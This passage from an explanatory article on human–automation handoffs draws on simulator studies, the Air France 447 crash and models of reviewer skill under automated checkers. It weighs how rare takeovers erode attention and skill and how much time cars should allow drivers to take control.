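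The formula *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*) omits the risk from whatever replaces a removed handoff, because it includes only failures of the handoffs that remain. If a designer removes *k* handoffs and the substitute for each one causes harm with probability *q*, then *k* × *q* must be added to the total. Assuming the other handoffs stay as safe as they were, removing a handoff reduces the risk only if *q* is smaller than the chance of an uncaught failure in that handoff. For example, keeping a car in automatic mode through roadworks removes a handoff, but it doesn't make the car safer if the car can't detect the barriers.

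That assumption about the other handoffs is the one these studies test least. Anaesthetists hand over routinely at work, the families with insulin pumps did it almost every day, and the testers answered requests throughout a session, so all of them had plenty of recent practice. The evidence of fatigue comes from people who had too many handoffs, so it can't be extended to a driver who takes over once a year.

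## What happens when handoffs become rare

A driver who takes over from a car once a year may be worse at it for two reasons. Attention drifts from the road during a long automatic drive, and the skill of taking over fades in the months between takeovers. Both would support Bainbridge's argument. Either could also push the failure rate per handoff past the break-even point, which is about 2.5 times the old rate when a designer cuts ten handoffs to four.

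Lost attention and lost skill probably need different remedies. Ten minutes of manual driving may restore a driver's attention, but it is unlikely to restore a skill the driver last used a year ago.

### Attention during long automatic operation

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short period of manual control helps people notice when automation fails. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while automation handled the engine's status, and they had to catch the automation's failures.

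In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed it back to the automation. In another, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. In the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

All the groups caught few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten manual minutes, both groups that had taken the task back caught significantly more. The improvement among the poor monitors would be weak evidence by itself, because people selected for a bad score tend to do better next time anyway. But the group in which everyone took over was not selected by score, and it improved too.

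This experiment is evidence for adding some handoffs. The manual period required two, one to the person and one back, and it made people better at catching failures that came without an alert. A Level 2 driver has to catch the same kind of failure when the car doesn't detect a stationary truck. But the experiment measured how well people notice a failure, not how well they take control afterwards, and because the engine display was simulated, a bad handoff couldn't hurt anyone.

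Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured where people looked during 90 minutes of similar work, in which they handled three tasks at once, one of them automated. Participants spent less and less time looking at the automation when it was perfectly reliable, and more and more when it was totally unreliable. Planned takeover sessions made both trends much smaller. Without those sessions, the more people came to trust the automation, the less they looked at it.

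People can reasonably look away from a machine that has never failed, especially when they have two other jobs to do, so telling them to pay more attention is unlikely to work for long. A planned takeover gives them a reason to look, which matters because nobody can tell from a good record when the first failure will come.

### Which flying skills pilots keep

Skill fades more slowly than attention, and some skills fade much more than others. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' hand-eye skills had held up well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognizing abnormal situations.

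Airline pilots fly regularly, but they let automation handle much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, examined how this affects their skills. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. A second pilot carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

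| Skill | Pilots who practised it at least sometimes | Result in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand without autopilot or flight director | 2 of 16 | Mostly intact, a little rusty |
| Navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer | 0 of 16 | Only one pilot made no significant error |
| Recognizing faulty instruments | 7 of 16 | 15 of 16 came close to a stall when the airspeed readings failed |

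(A flight director shows the pilot which way to steer. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.)

Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so the navigation errors did not come from forgetting how to work the equipment. They came later, when the pilots had to work out where they were and what came next. Four pilots never set the final approach course printed on their charts, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing.

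To test how pilots handle faulty instruments, Casner and colleagues switched off the warnings that normally identify a failure. When they made every airspeed reading in the cockpit false, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the readings until they triggered the stall warning. Eight pilots triggered it no more than twice, while the other eight triggered it between four and 13 times before they solved the problem.

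Taking over part of a job may be harder than taking over all of it, as with the accidental overrides of Tesla's Autopilot. When pilots broke off a landing and steered by hand while the automatic throttle controlled the speed, they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds. When they flew without the flight director and worked the throttle themselves, they strayed from two of 32. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots may not fully understand the automatic throttle when they use it without the autopilot.

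The experiment also connects fading skill with drifting attention. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot, and 7 percent when they flew by hand without the flight director. The pilots whose minds wandered most also made the most navigation errors and took longest to sort out the false airspeed. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots get some practice while the automation flies, but only if they follow closely what it is doing. If so, pilots can still practice often when handoffs are rare.

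However, the study included only 16 pilots, and the link could also arise because weaker pilots find it harder to concentrate. Casner and colleagues also did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so the results show which skills are weak now but not how much each has faded. The 1971 experiment did measure the change, and the same skills were vulnerable.

### Takeover practice in cars

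Drivers who have practised takeovers seem to respond faster. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) covers 304 takeovers by 104 people in a driving simulator, some requested by the car and others chosen by the driver. Drivers who had switched control before and were familiar with automated vehicles had a notably lower risk of an "unsafe" takeover after a request.

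Ansar and Farooq counted a takeover as unsafe if the driver took more than 3.55 seconds to respond. They set this threshold by multiplying the average response time of 2.63 seconds by 1.35, because a real driver would not be expecting the request. They excluded attempts that ended in a crash from this analysis, so the analysis can't show whether experienced drivers crash less. A quick response can also be dangerous if the driver swerves into another car.

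Drivers with earlier experience of automated cars found takeovers less demanding when they chose the moment themselves, but not when the takeover was requested. Ansar and Farooq did not assign that experience at random, and people who seek out automated cars may be quicker to begin with. The result makes it plausible that practice helps, but it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, which matters most for a handoff that comes once a year.

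### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France flight 447 received control abruptly, a situation they had seldom practised for. The flight left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic early the next morning, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, gives a second-by-second account of what happened.

The Airbus A330 was flying at night at about 35,000 feet, at the edge of a cloud layer. The captain had gone to rest eight minutes earlier and left two copilots in charge. At 2:10:05 the autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The copilot in the right seat said "I have the controls", the response he had learned. There had been no takeover request, so he had no time to prepare before taking control.

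The aircraft also lost its normal protection against stalling, because without reliable airspeed data the flight computers switched to a backup mode called alternate law. The copilot moved the stick from side to side, almost to its limits, and pulled it back. Within about ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees, and a stall warning had sounded briefly.

Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the copilot in the left seat said "we've lost the speeds". He had noticed the right symptom, but neither man called for the corresponding procedure. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the display showed a rapid series of messages about the consequences and none about the disagreement itself. The left-seat copilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. His colleague lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

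At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the handoff, the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The right-seat copilot selected full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. Two more unverified handoffs, this time between control stations, began at 2:11:37, when the left-seat copilot transferred control to his own stick. His colleague took it back almost at once without saying anything.

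The captain came back about 90 seconds after the disconnection. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning had just stopped. The aircraft was still stalled, but the measured speed had dropped so low that the computers rejected the readings that trigger the warning. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the correct action appeared to make things worse. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the handoff.

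Lack of practice was one of several causes the BEA identified. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous six months, but neither had trained for it at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is much smaller. The exercise also lacked the stream of failure messages they faced that night. They had experienced stalls only in basic training and in one or two low-altitude simulator sessions, in which they knew the warning was coming.

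The BEA also lists the lack of an airspeed message, the shock of the disconnection, poor coordination between the copilots and a flight director that at times displayed commands to climb. Drifting attention was probably a smaller factor, because the crew had just changed course to avoid bad weather and were watching for turbulence.

Lack of practice made a crash more likely, but it does not explain this one by itself. The BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews had not used the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant, but they had stayed close enough to their flight paths.

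In response to those earlier flights, Airbus and Air France decided to replace the probes with a model meant to ice up less, and Air France modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. That should make the handoff rarer, which lowers *n*. But the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities also assumed that a written procedure would keep *p* low for the handoffs that remained, and the BEA found that they had overlooked how often crews failed to apply it.

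### When the automated checker gets better

The same problem can arise when people check the work of machines. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that uses both an automated checker and human reviewers to find errors, for example in software changes. When the checker fails, the reviewers have to find errors without it. The organization decides how much to spend on keeping them in practice, and it bears the full cost of every error they miss.

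| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from the model, not from measurements. In the model, the organization with the best checker does no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its reviewers are barely better than people with no special training. The gap then narrows because retraining begins at once.

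The explanation lies in how the two sources of evidence combine. The model measures the ability to tell errors from sound work by an index, *d*′, which compares the share of errors caught with the share of false alarms:

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound work flagged)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. If the reviewers' evidence is independent of the checker's, their squared indices add. The best checker contributes 16 to the total and the reviewers about 0.7. One more unit of human skill would raise detection by 0.2 percentage points while the checker works, but by about 16 points when the checker fails. An organization that expects few failures will see little reason to pay for the extra skill, even if it fully understands the risk.

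Over a long period that includes the failures, the organization with the better checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8 percent compared with 15 percent for the organization with the worst checker. Relying on people less often can reduce total risk even when they become much worse at the job, as the break-even calculation also implies. In the model, however, errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. If a single software change both disables the checker and introduces errors, reviewers will be least able to find errors when errors are most common.

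Retraining after a failure may come too late. Suppose that reviewers lose 10 percent of their skill in each period without practice, and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. Their skill will decline three times by the last period before the training takes effect. To still have enough skill then, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill they need.

Evidence that real reviewers lose skill in this way is limited. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel (Budzyń et al., 2025). After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in how hard the doctors looked may explain some of the drop.

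### Simulators, manual periods and drills

People can practise rare emergencies in a simulator as often as they like without danger. Gan and Gan cite work by McGaghie and colleagues (2011) in which simulation with deliberate practice did better than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. But the copilots of flight 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, and this did not help them recognize it in flight. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, pilots who said their airline training sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others.

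The content of the training may explain this. Airlines tend to have pilots rehearse a few familiar failures, and the pilots know roughly what is coming. The BEA notes that such sessions leave out the startle effect and can't reproduce every way airspeed readings fail. Varied and unexpected failures would probably be better practice, though pilots in a simulator still know their lives are not in danger.

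Planned manual periods let people practise on the real system when little can go wrong. Airline pilots already do this to some extent. In Casner's study, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough, because the flight director still determines what the pilot should do. People can keep the skills that fade fastest only if manual periods include thinking tasks, such as navigating without the flight computer, as well as steering.

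Every manual period also adds two handoffs, which carry some risk. If four critical handoffs a year each fail 3 percent of the time, and a monthly manual period lowers that rate to 1 percent, expected failures fall from 0.12 to 0.04 a year. The 24 extra handoffs are worthwhile only if fewer than 1 in 300 of them leads to an uncaught failure. That should be easy to achieve on a straight, empty road in daylight, with the automation ready to take control back.

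Practice is harder to justify if the aim is to keep attention from drifting, because it must then be much more frequent. *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, a thesis from the University of Central Florida, examines five-minute manual periods separated by about 20 minutes of automation. Over 300 hours of driving, that schedule would add 1,440 handoffs. If the benefit were the same, no more than one in 18,000 of these handoffs could lead to an uncaught failure. The benefit may be larger, because the driver would also be more alert between manual periods, but few people would buy a self-driving car that interrupted them so often.

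Unlike manual periods, drills are unannounced. A supervisor can plant an error in otherwise sound work and see whether the reviewer finds it. Drills suit software much better than cars, because someone can remove a planted error before release, while a surprise drill in traffic would itself be a critical handoff.

Some regulators already require regular practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for reactor operators. Operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, pass an operating test every year and rehearse specified abnormal events. An operator who misses the minimum number of shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. American airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

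A minimum like this helps only if it covers the skill needed in an emergency. The left-seat copilot of flight 447 had flown the outward leg to Rio to keep his qualification up to date. That gave him a recent landing but no practice in flying by hand at 35,000 feet.

### Which handoffs to cut and which to keep

Whether fewer handoffs make a system more reliable depends on which kind are removed. Unplanned critical handoffs, like the one on flight 447, are worth cutting because they come when something has already gone wrong and leave little time to correct a mistake. Planned low-risk handoffs are worth keeping, or even adding, if they give people practice for the critical ones that remain. Removing both kinds reduces the number of handoffs in the inventory but may make the system worse.

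The evidence for this advice is strongest on attention. Two experiments tested planned manual periods directly, though both were laboratory studies that lasted about an hour and a half.

The evidence is less direct for skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on flying a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. Planned practice therefore probably helps, but pilots who are already good at flying by hand may also do it more often.

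None of these studies made real critical handoffs rarer and measured how much the failure rate then rose, so we don't know whether it would be closer to 1.2 times or five times as high. Until someone measures this, cutting critical handoffs by a small fraction is risky if people also lose practice. Removing nearly all of them is much safer, because even a large rise in the failure rate would not cancel the gain. Going from 100 handoffs a year to one reduces total failures unless the failure rate rises 100-fold, which is impossible if people failed more than 1 percent of the time to begin with.

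## How much time to allow for a handoff

A designer who keeps a critical handoff has to decide how long before its limit the system should request a takeover. Most research on this question concerns Level 3 cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on it in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and concluded that no fixed time budget can suit every driver and situation. Takeover times vary widely between people, and researchers have also used the same name for different measurements.

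### From the request to stable control

The measured length of a handoff depends on which step is counted as its end. Suppose a driver is watching a film when the car detects a crash ahead and sounds a takeover request. The driver looks up, puts both hands on the wheel and perhaps presses a button to switch to manual driving. The driver then makes a first deliberate input, such as braking or steering towards the other lane, but still has to get past the crash and settle back into normal driving. These steps can overlap.

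| Event | How researchers detect it | What the driver may still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes return to the road | Eye tracker | Understand the traffic |
| Driver is physically ready | Hands on the wheel, or a button press | Decide what to do |
| First deliberate input | Wheel turned more than 2 degrees, or brake pedal pressed more than 10 percent | Avoid the obstacle |
| Evasive action ends | Lane change complete, or braking over | Settle into normal driving |
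| Stable driving | No agreed measure | Nothing |

An international technical report, ISO 21959, defines takeover time as ending when manual driving starts. Some researchers place that start at the moment the driver is physically ready, and others at the driver's first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues used the first deliberate input in their review, partly because two earlier studies had found that the time drivers need to get physically ready varies little between situations. Getting ready is probably close to a reflex, so a designer who timed only button presses could miss most of the difference between an easy takeover and a hard one.

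Even the deliberate input is a rough measure, because the thresholds detect only movement. A startled driver who jerks the wheel by three degrees counts as having taken over, even if they don't yet understand what is ahead.

In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) timed the glance, the button press and the deliberate input separately in a driving simulator. Drivers who were more alert and more aware of their surroundings looked up and pressed the button sooner. The deliberate input depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what a driver can manage and what the task demands. A driver who presses the button quickly may therefore still be slow to take real control.

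### How long people take

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined takeover times measured in 129 studies. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, the mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Each mean covers a group of drivers, so individual times must have varied at least as much.

Times from road tests are shorter. In 2019, Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported. The manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. That average must give more weight to manufacturers with more takeovers, because a plain average of the four means would be at least about 1.4 seconds. The slowest manufacturer therefore accounts for at most about 14 percent of the takeovers. Road tests also usually use trained drivers whose job is to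 watch the road, and somebody watching a film would probably take longer.

Drivers take longer to take over control in heavy traffic. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers were about as quick. But in a 2018 study by Li and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger ones. Response time also depends on the type of signal. In a 2019 study by Yoon and colleagues, drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a purely visual request and 2.15 seconds when the car also vibrated.

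In these three experiments, the standard deviation within each group was between 0.8 and 1.8 seconds, which is large compared with the averages. Takeover times were also skewed to the right in several studies, with most drivers responding within a few seconds but a minority taking much longer.

### Why the average is the wrong design figure

If a time budget equalled the average takeover time, many drivers would not yet have taken control when the system reached its limit. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the takeover time follows a bell curve, gives an idea of how many. Suppose, for illustration, that the median is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. The mean is then 2.8 seconds, close to the average that Zhang and colleagues found, and the ordinary standard deviation is 1.5 seconds. The share of drivers who take longer than a time budget of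 *b* seconds is

1 − Φ(ln(*b*/2.5) / 0.5)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from its centre. With a budget equal to the mean, 40 percent of drivers would be too late. With five seconds, *z* is ln 2 / 0.5, or 1.39, and 8 percent would be too late.

A driver who makes the first input just before the limit has no time left to steer around an obstacle. The last column of this table shows how many drivers would have less than four seconds left, the shortest time that met the collision target in Li and colleagues' 2021 study.

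| Time budget | No deliberate input before the limit | Less than four seconds left after the first input |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 8% | 97% |
| 7 seconds | 2% | 36% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 4% |
| 15 seconds | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Seven seconds looks generous beside an average of 2.8, but it leaves more than a third of these drivers short of time to act.

The skew matters most for the slowest drivers. The lognormal distribution puts one driver in 360 beyond ten seconds, compared with about one in a million for a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. That share is also very sensitive to the spread. Raising the log standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it from 0.3 to 1 percent. In an experiment with 500 takeovers, this would mean about five responses slower than ten seconds instead of about one, so most experiments are too small to show which value is right.

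Real drivers may fail to respond in time more often than in this example. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel et al., 2025) reports a simulator study in which 29 people had seven seconds to press a button before the car would hit an obstacle. Responses took 2.69 seconds on average, but 18 of the 232 requests, nearly 8 percent, got no response, and the car braked to a halt by itself. That is nearly four times the 2 percent in the example, even though pressing a button is easier than making a deliberate input.

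The average of 2.69 seconds leaves out the missed requests. Counting each one as seven seconds would raise it to about 3.0, but even that is too low, because those people would have taken longer than seven seconds, and nobody knows how much longer. Fifteen of the 18 missed requests had appeared on a screen beside the steering wheel, and the other three on the windscreen in the driver's line of sight. Some people may never have noticed the request, and a better signal would help them more than extra time.

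### Fixed time budgets

Experiments most often give drivers seven seconds to take over, a figure that researchers usually trace to a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, a review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. Gold and colleagues themselves pointed out that drivers with seven seconds were poorly aware of the situation, and Eriksson and Stanton reported in 2017 that seven seconds might not meet the needs of most drivers in real takeovers. Mercedes-Benz allowed ten seconds in its Level 3 cars, according to the review.

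The review lists 11 studies that recommended a time budget, and their recommendations range from five to 15 seconds. Much of that variation comes from which budgets the researchers chose to try. Five studies compared only two budgets, and all five favoured the longer one, which was between seven and eight seconds. Wu and colleagues (2024) tried three, seven, 11 and 15 seconds, and recommended 15. These results are good evidence that the shorter budgets were too short, but they don't show that the longest was long enough.

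Researchers also disagree about what a time budget should achieve. Yin and Pan (2020) asked older people how they felt about the takeover, and the participants preferred 45 seconds to 15. Wan and Wu (2018) wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. They tested budgets of up to a minute and considered ten seconds acceptable.

The right time budget depends on speed, because a faster car travels farther in the same number of seconds. In seven seconds, a car covers 156 metres at 80 km/h and 253 metres at 130 km/h. Tanshi and Söffker found in 2022 that seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. To give ten seconds' notice at 130 km/h, a car has to detect a situation it can't handle from 361 metres away. That is easy if the situation is the end of a motorway, which is on the map, but much harder if it is a crash.

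The car can extend the time budget by slowing down. At 100 km/h, an obstacle seven seconds away is 194 metres away. If the car starts braking gently when it requests the handoff, losing one metre per second of speed every second, the driver gets 8.2 seconds instead of seven. If it brakes twice as hard, it stops just short of the obstacle. Stopping in a traffic lane has its own dangers, but it means a driver who responds late doesn't automatically crash. Designers should therefore design the time budget and the fallback together.

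### Can a time budget be too long?

In their review, Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the time a driver needs, reach a peak, and then slowly get worse. They drew this inverted U as a qualitative sketch and call for simulator experiments to test it, with budgets from very short to excessively long.

The evidence for the rising part of the curve is fairly good, since drivers with too little time overreacted or crashed more in several experiments. The evidence for the falling part is much weaker. Huang and Pitts warned in 2022 that drivers may mistake very early requests for false alarms, but they tested only budgets of four and seven seconds, and they recommended seven. Wan and Wu found no significant gain in safety from the longest budgets, which suggests a plateau rather than a decline.

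Gomaa and colleagues tested longer budgets in their second study. Thirty-seven people, with an average age of about 25, had four, eight or 12 seconds to press the button, with a countdown on the screen. There was no obstacle ahead, and the car stopped driving itself when the countdown ended. People took longer to press the button when they had more time, averaging 2.7 seconds with the four-second budget, 3.4 with eight and 3.7 with 12. Even so, with 12 seconds instead of four, they had an average of seven more seconds left after pressing it.

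People felt more hurried with a four-second time budget than with a 12-second one, but the length of the budget had no significant effect on how they steered, controlled their speed or looked around. This is weak evidence that long budgets do no harm, because the study was small and a slow response carried no danger. Gomaa and colleagues recommend 12 seconds in complex surroundings, but their test did not find that a longer budget helps more there.

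The outcome in the inverted U combines safety, comfort and efficiency. Liang and colleagues expect safety itself to stay high as the time budget lengthens. If they are right, designers should err toward a longer budget, because too much time is mostly a nuisance, while too little can cause a crash.

A request to take over can also come too early. A car that gives a minute's notice has to predict its limits a minute ahead, and predictions that far ahead will be wrong more often. Each unnecessary request adds a handoff and gives the driver a reason to ignore the next request. An early warning that doesn't yet call for action may avoid some of these problems.

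### Adaptive time budgets

An adaptive time budget changes with the driver and the situation. The system predicts the takeover time and adds a buffer, which covers errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to act:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

With a buffer of six seconds, a driver whose predicted takeover time is two seconds would get eight seconds, and one whose predicted time is five seconds would get 11. Liang and colleagues calculate that the budgets recommended in earlier studies left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But many of those budgets were the longest the researchers had tested, so the six-second figure partly reflects which budgets they chose to test.

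Liang and colleagues' 2025 paper on adaptive budgets looks at the buffer more directly. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 people aged 18 to 72 each took over nine times on a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. The experiment combined three levels of traffic with three levels of memory-task difficulty. Each request to take over came seven seconds before the car would reach a collision ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to get past it. Afterwards, drivers rated the takeover and said how many seconds more or less they would have liked.

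Heavier traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and lower satisfaction, which supports the argument against a single fixed time budget. Takeovers went best when drivers had five or six seconds left after their first input, and Liang and colleagues suggest this may be the best buffer.

However, the budget was always seven seconds, so drivers with five or six seconds left had responded within about two seconds. They may have done well because they were quick or because the situation was easy, and the buffer itself may have contributed little. The experiment also couldn't show whether a buffer of eight or ten seconds would be better. A fairer test would assign buffers of different lengths at random.

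What drivers said they wanted may be more useful. Their preferred time budget rose with their takeover time, and this equation fits the medians well:

Preferred time budget = 6.14 + 0.86 × takeover time

A driver who takes two seconds to take over would want 7.9 seconds, and one who takes five would want 10.4. Liang and colleagues turn the preferences into a simpler rule, which adds 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. Unlike the equation, this rule can give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 gets only 8.40.

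The rule matched drivers' preferences with an average error 13 percent smaller than that of a fixed seven seconds. This is a weak comparison, because drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, and a fixed budget of eight or nine seconds might have done as well. Liang and colleagues also derived the rule from the same drivers' answers, and they acknowledge that nobody in the experiment experienced an adaptive budget.

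### How well a car could predict takeover time

To adapt the time budget to the driver, the car must predict how long the driver will need before it requests a takeover. In their study of takeover performance, Liang and colleagues tried to predict takeover times using data from 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, apparently from the same experiment. Predictions based only on drivers' traits, such as age, experience and driving style, were off by an average of 1.01 seconds. Adding measures of awareness and spare capacity reduced the average error to 0.88 seconds.

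Much of that improvement would not be available to a real car, because the car has to set the time budget before some of the additional measures exist. These include how drivers looked at the mirrors after the request and how they rated their own ability after each takeover.

The size of the errors also affects the buffer. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 1.31 seconds with traits alone. If the errors followed a bell curve with that spread, the buffer would need about three seconds just to cover the error in 99 percent of takeovers. Adding four seconds to act would bring the buffer to seven seconds, longer than either buffer in the proposed rule. Seven seconds may still be too short because takeover times are skewed.

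It isn't clear that traits help much. Forecasting the group's average time for every driver would give a root-mean-square error equal to the standard deviation, which was between 0.8 and 1.8 seconds in the groups described earlier. An error of 1.31 seconds is well within that range.

Information about the current situation is more promising. Among possible inputs, the review by Liang and colleagues rates sensors that measure traffic or detect hands and feet on the controls as widely validated. It rates cameras that track the driver's attention and wearable heart monitors as emerging. Cameras can be less reliable in poor light or when their view is blocked, and heart monitors can be less reliable when the driver moves.

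Because these predictions are so uncertain, a safer design would set a fixed minimum notice period, based on slow drivers and any legal requirement, and use the prediction only to lengthen it. A wrong prediction could then give the driver more notice than necessary, but never less than the minimum.

### Drivers outside the simulator

The people in these experiments were expecting a request to take over. In the Delft experiment, drivers practised for ten minutes, then received nine requests in one session, each between 30 and 60 seconds after the car began driving itself. A driver on an ordinary trip may have been watching a film for an hour and may not have had a request for months.

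A modest delay greatly increases the share of drivers who run out of time. The virtual-reality study of takeover practice used a factor of 1.35 to allow for surprise. Multiplying every time in the lognormal example by that factor raises the share of drivers who miss a ten-second budget from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, and the share who miss a seven-second budget from 2 to 7 percent.

The volunteers were also alert. Feldhütter and colleagues found in earlier work that tired drivers given five seconds to take over braked harder, steered worse and had a higher risk of crashing than alert ones. But the short response times in road-test reports suggest that drivers may respond faster when the danger is real, at least if they are watching the road.

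Liang and colleagues excluded 16 of the 513 takeovers in their study because the driver had either taken over before the request or forgotten to press the button that switched to manual control. Excluding them makes sense in a study of response times, but a driver who forgets the button has failed to complete the handoff, so the results leave out some informative failures.

Nobody crashed in the Delft experiment, but about 500 takeovers are too few to show that a time budget is safe. Even if every takeover were independent, seeing no crashes would be consistent with a true crash rate as high as one in 170.

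## Handing over control in stages

A longer time budget lets drivers prepare for a takeover, but it also lets them put it off. A staged handoff is meant to make better use of the time. It can use stepped warnings, where the automation keeps full control until the driver takes over, or gradual transfer, where the driver and the automation steer together for a few seconds.

### Warnings that come in steps

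Freeway exits suit stepped warnings because the map shows in advance when the car will have to hand over control. In a simulator experiment with 32 participants, *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) compared a single takeover request at an exit with a sequence of three messages: information, a warning and a command. The messages used speech, moving images or both. With the three-stage request, drivers looked at the road sooner, took over faster, trusted the car more and found the task less demanding.

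The benefit was largest for women and for drivers who did nothing until the command. The result for these late starters suggests that people who seem to ignore the early messages still use them to get ready, but it is tentative because they were only some of the 32 drivers. Three messages also usually take longer than one, so the extra notice may explain part of the improvement.

Hasegawa, Wu and Kihara (2024), in *Two-stage transition procedure reduces potential hazards on planned transitions in automated driving*, looked at what the early message should ask for. They compared a single takeover request with three procedures that gave drivers something beforehand:

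- A prenotification, which told drivers that a request was coming.
- A preparation request, which told them to stop what they were doing, free both hands and watch the traffic for about a minute.
- A preparation request combined with road signs.

Drivers who got the preparation request took over faster and failed fewer lane changes afterwards than those who got only the takeover request. Road signs helped further, but the prenotification by itself did not help.

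This suggests that advance notice helps little unless it includes an instruction. The preparation request puts the driver "on the loop", watching the road without steering, before the driver has to do anything harder. This takes a minute of the driver's free time at every planned handoff, which may be too much on a trip with many of them.

Hasegawa and colleagues also tracked where drivers looked. The drivers' eyes moved quickly over a wide area at first, and after about 20 seconds their gaze became steadier and more central. If drivers need that long to understand the traffic, the usual seven-second time budget is much too short. But they may take 20 seconds only because they have a full minute available. In a 2016 experiment by Louw and others that included fog and critical events, drivers' eye movements settled within one second.

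*Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues, cites that experiment and tests how much a longer warning alone can help. In a simulator, 16 people rode through a motorway traffic jam at 40 mph, either playing Tetris on a tablet or with no game. They got five or 50 seconds' notice before the automation switched off. The jam cleared just before the handoff, so the drivers could speed up.

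Over the next minute, drivers averaged 63.9 mph after the long notice and 60.7 mph after the short one, though the difference had mostly disappeared by the end. Pampel and colleagues interpret the quicker acceleration as a sign that drivers had prepared for the change in traffic. That is plausible, but speeding up is safe only if the driver has looked around, and the measures of visual search showed no significant difference. With 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but ten times as much notice seems to have produced only a small gain.

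### What drivers do with the extra time

In *Interrupted by my car?*, Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues argue that a handoff to a driver is an interruption, and that people deal with it in stages. In their model, a driver who is busy with a game or an email when the car signals a handoff looks up, goes back to the task, looks up again and only later puts it away.

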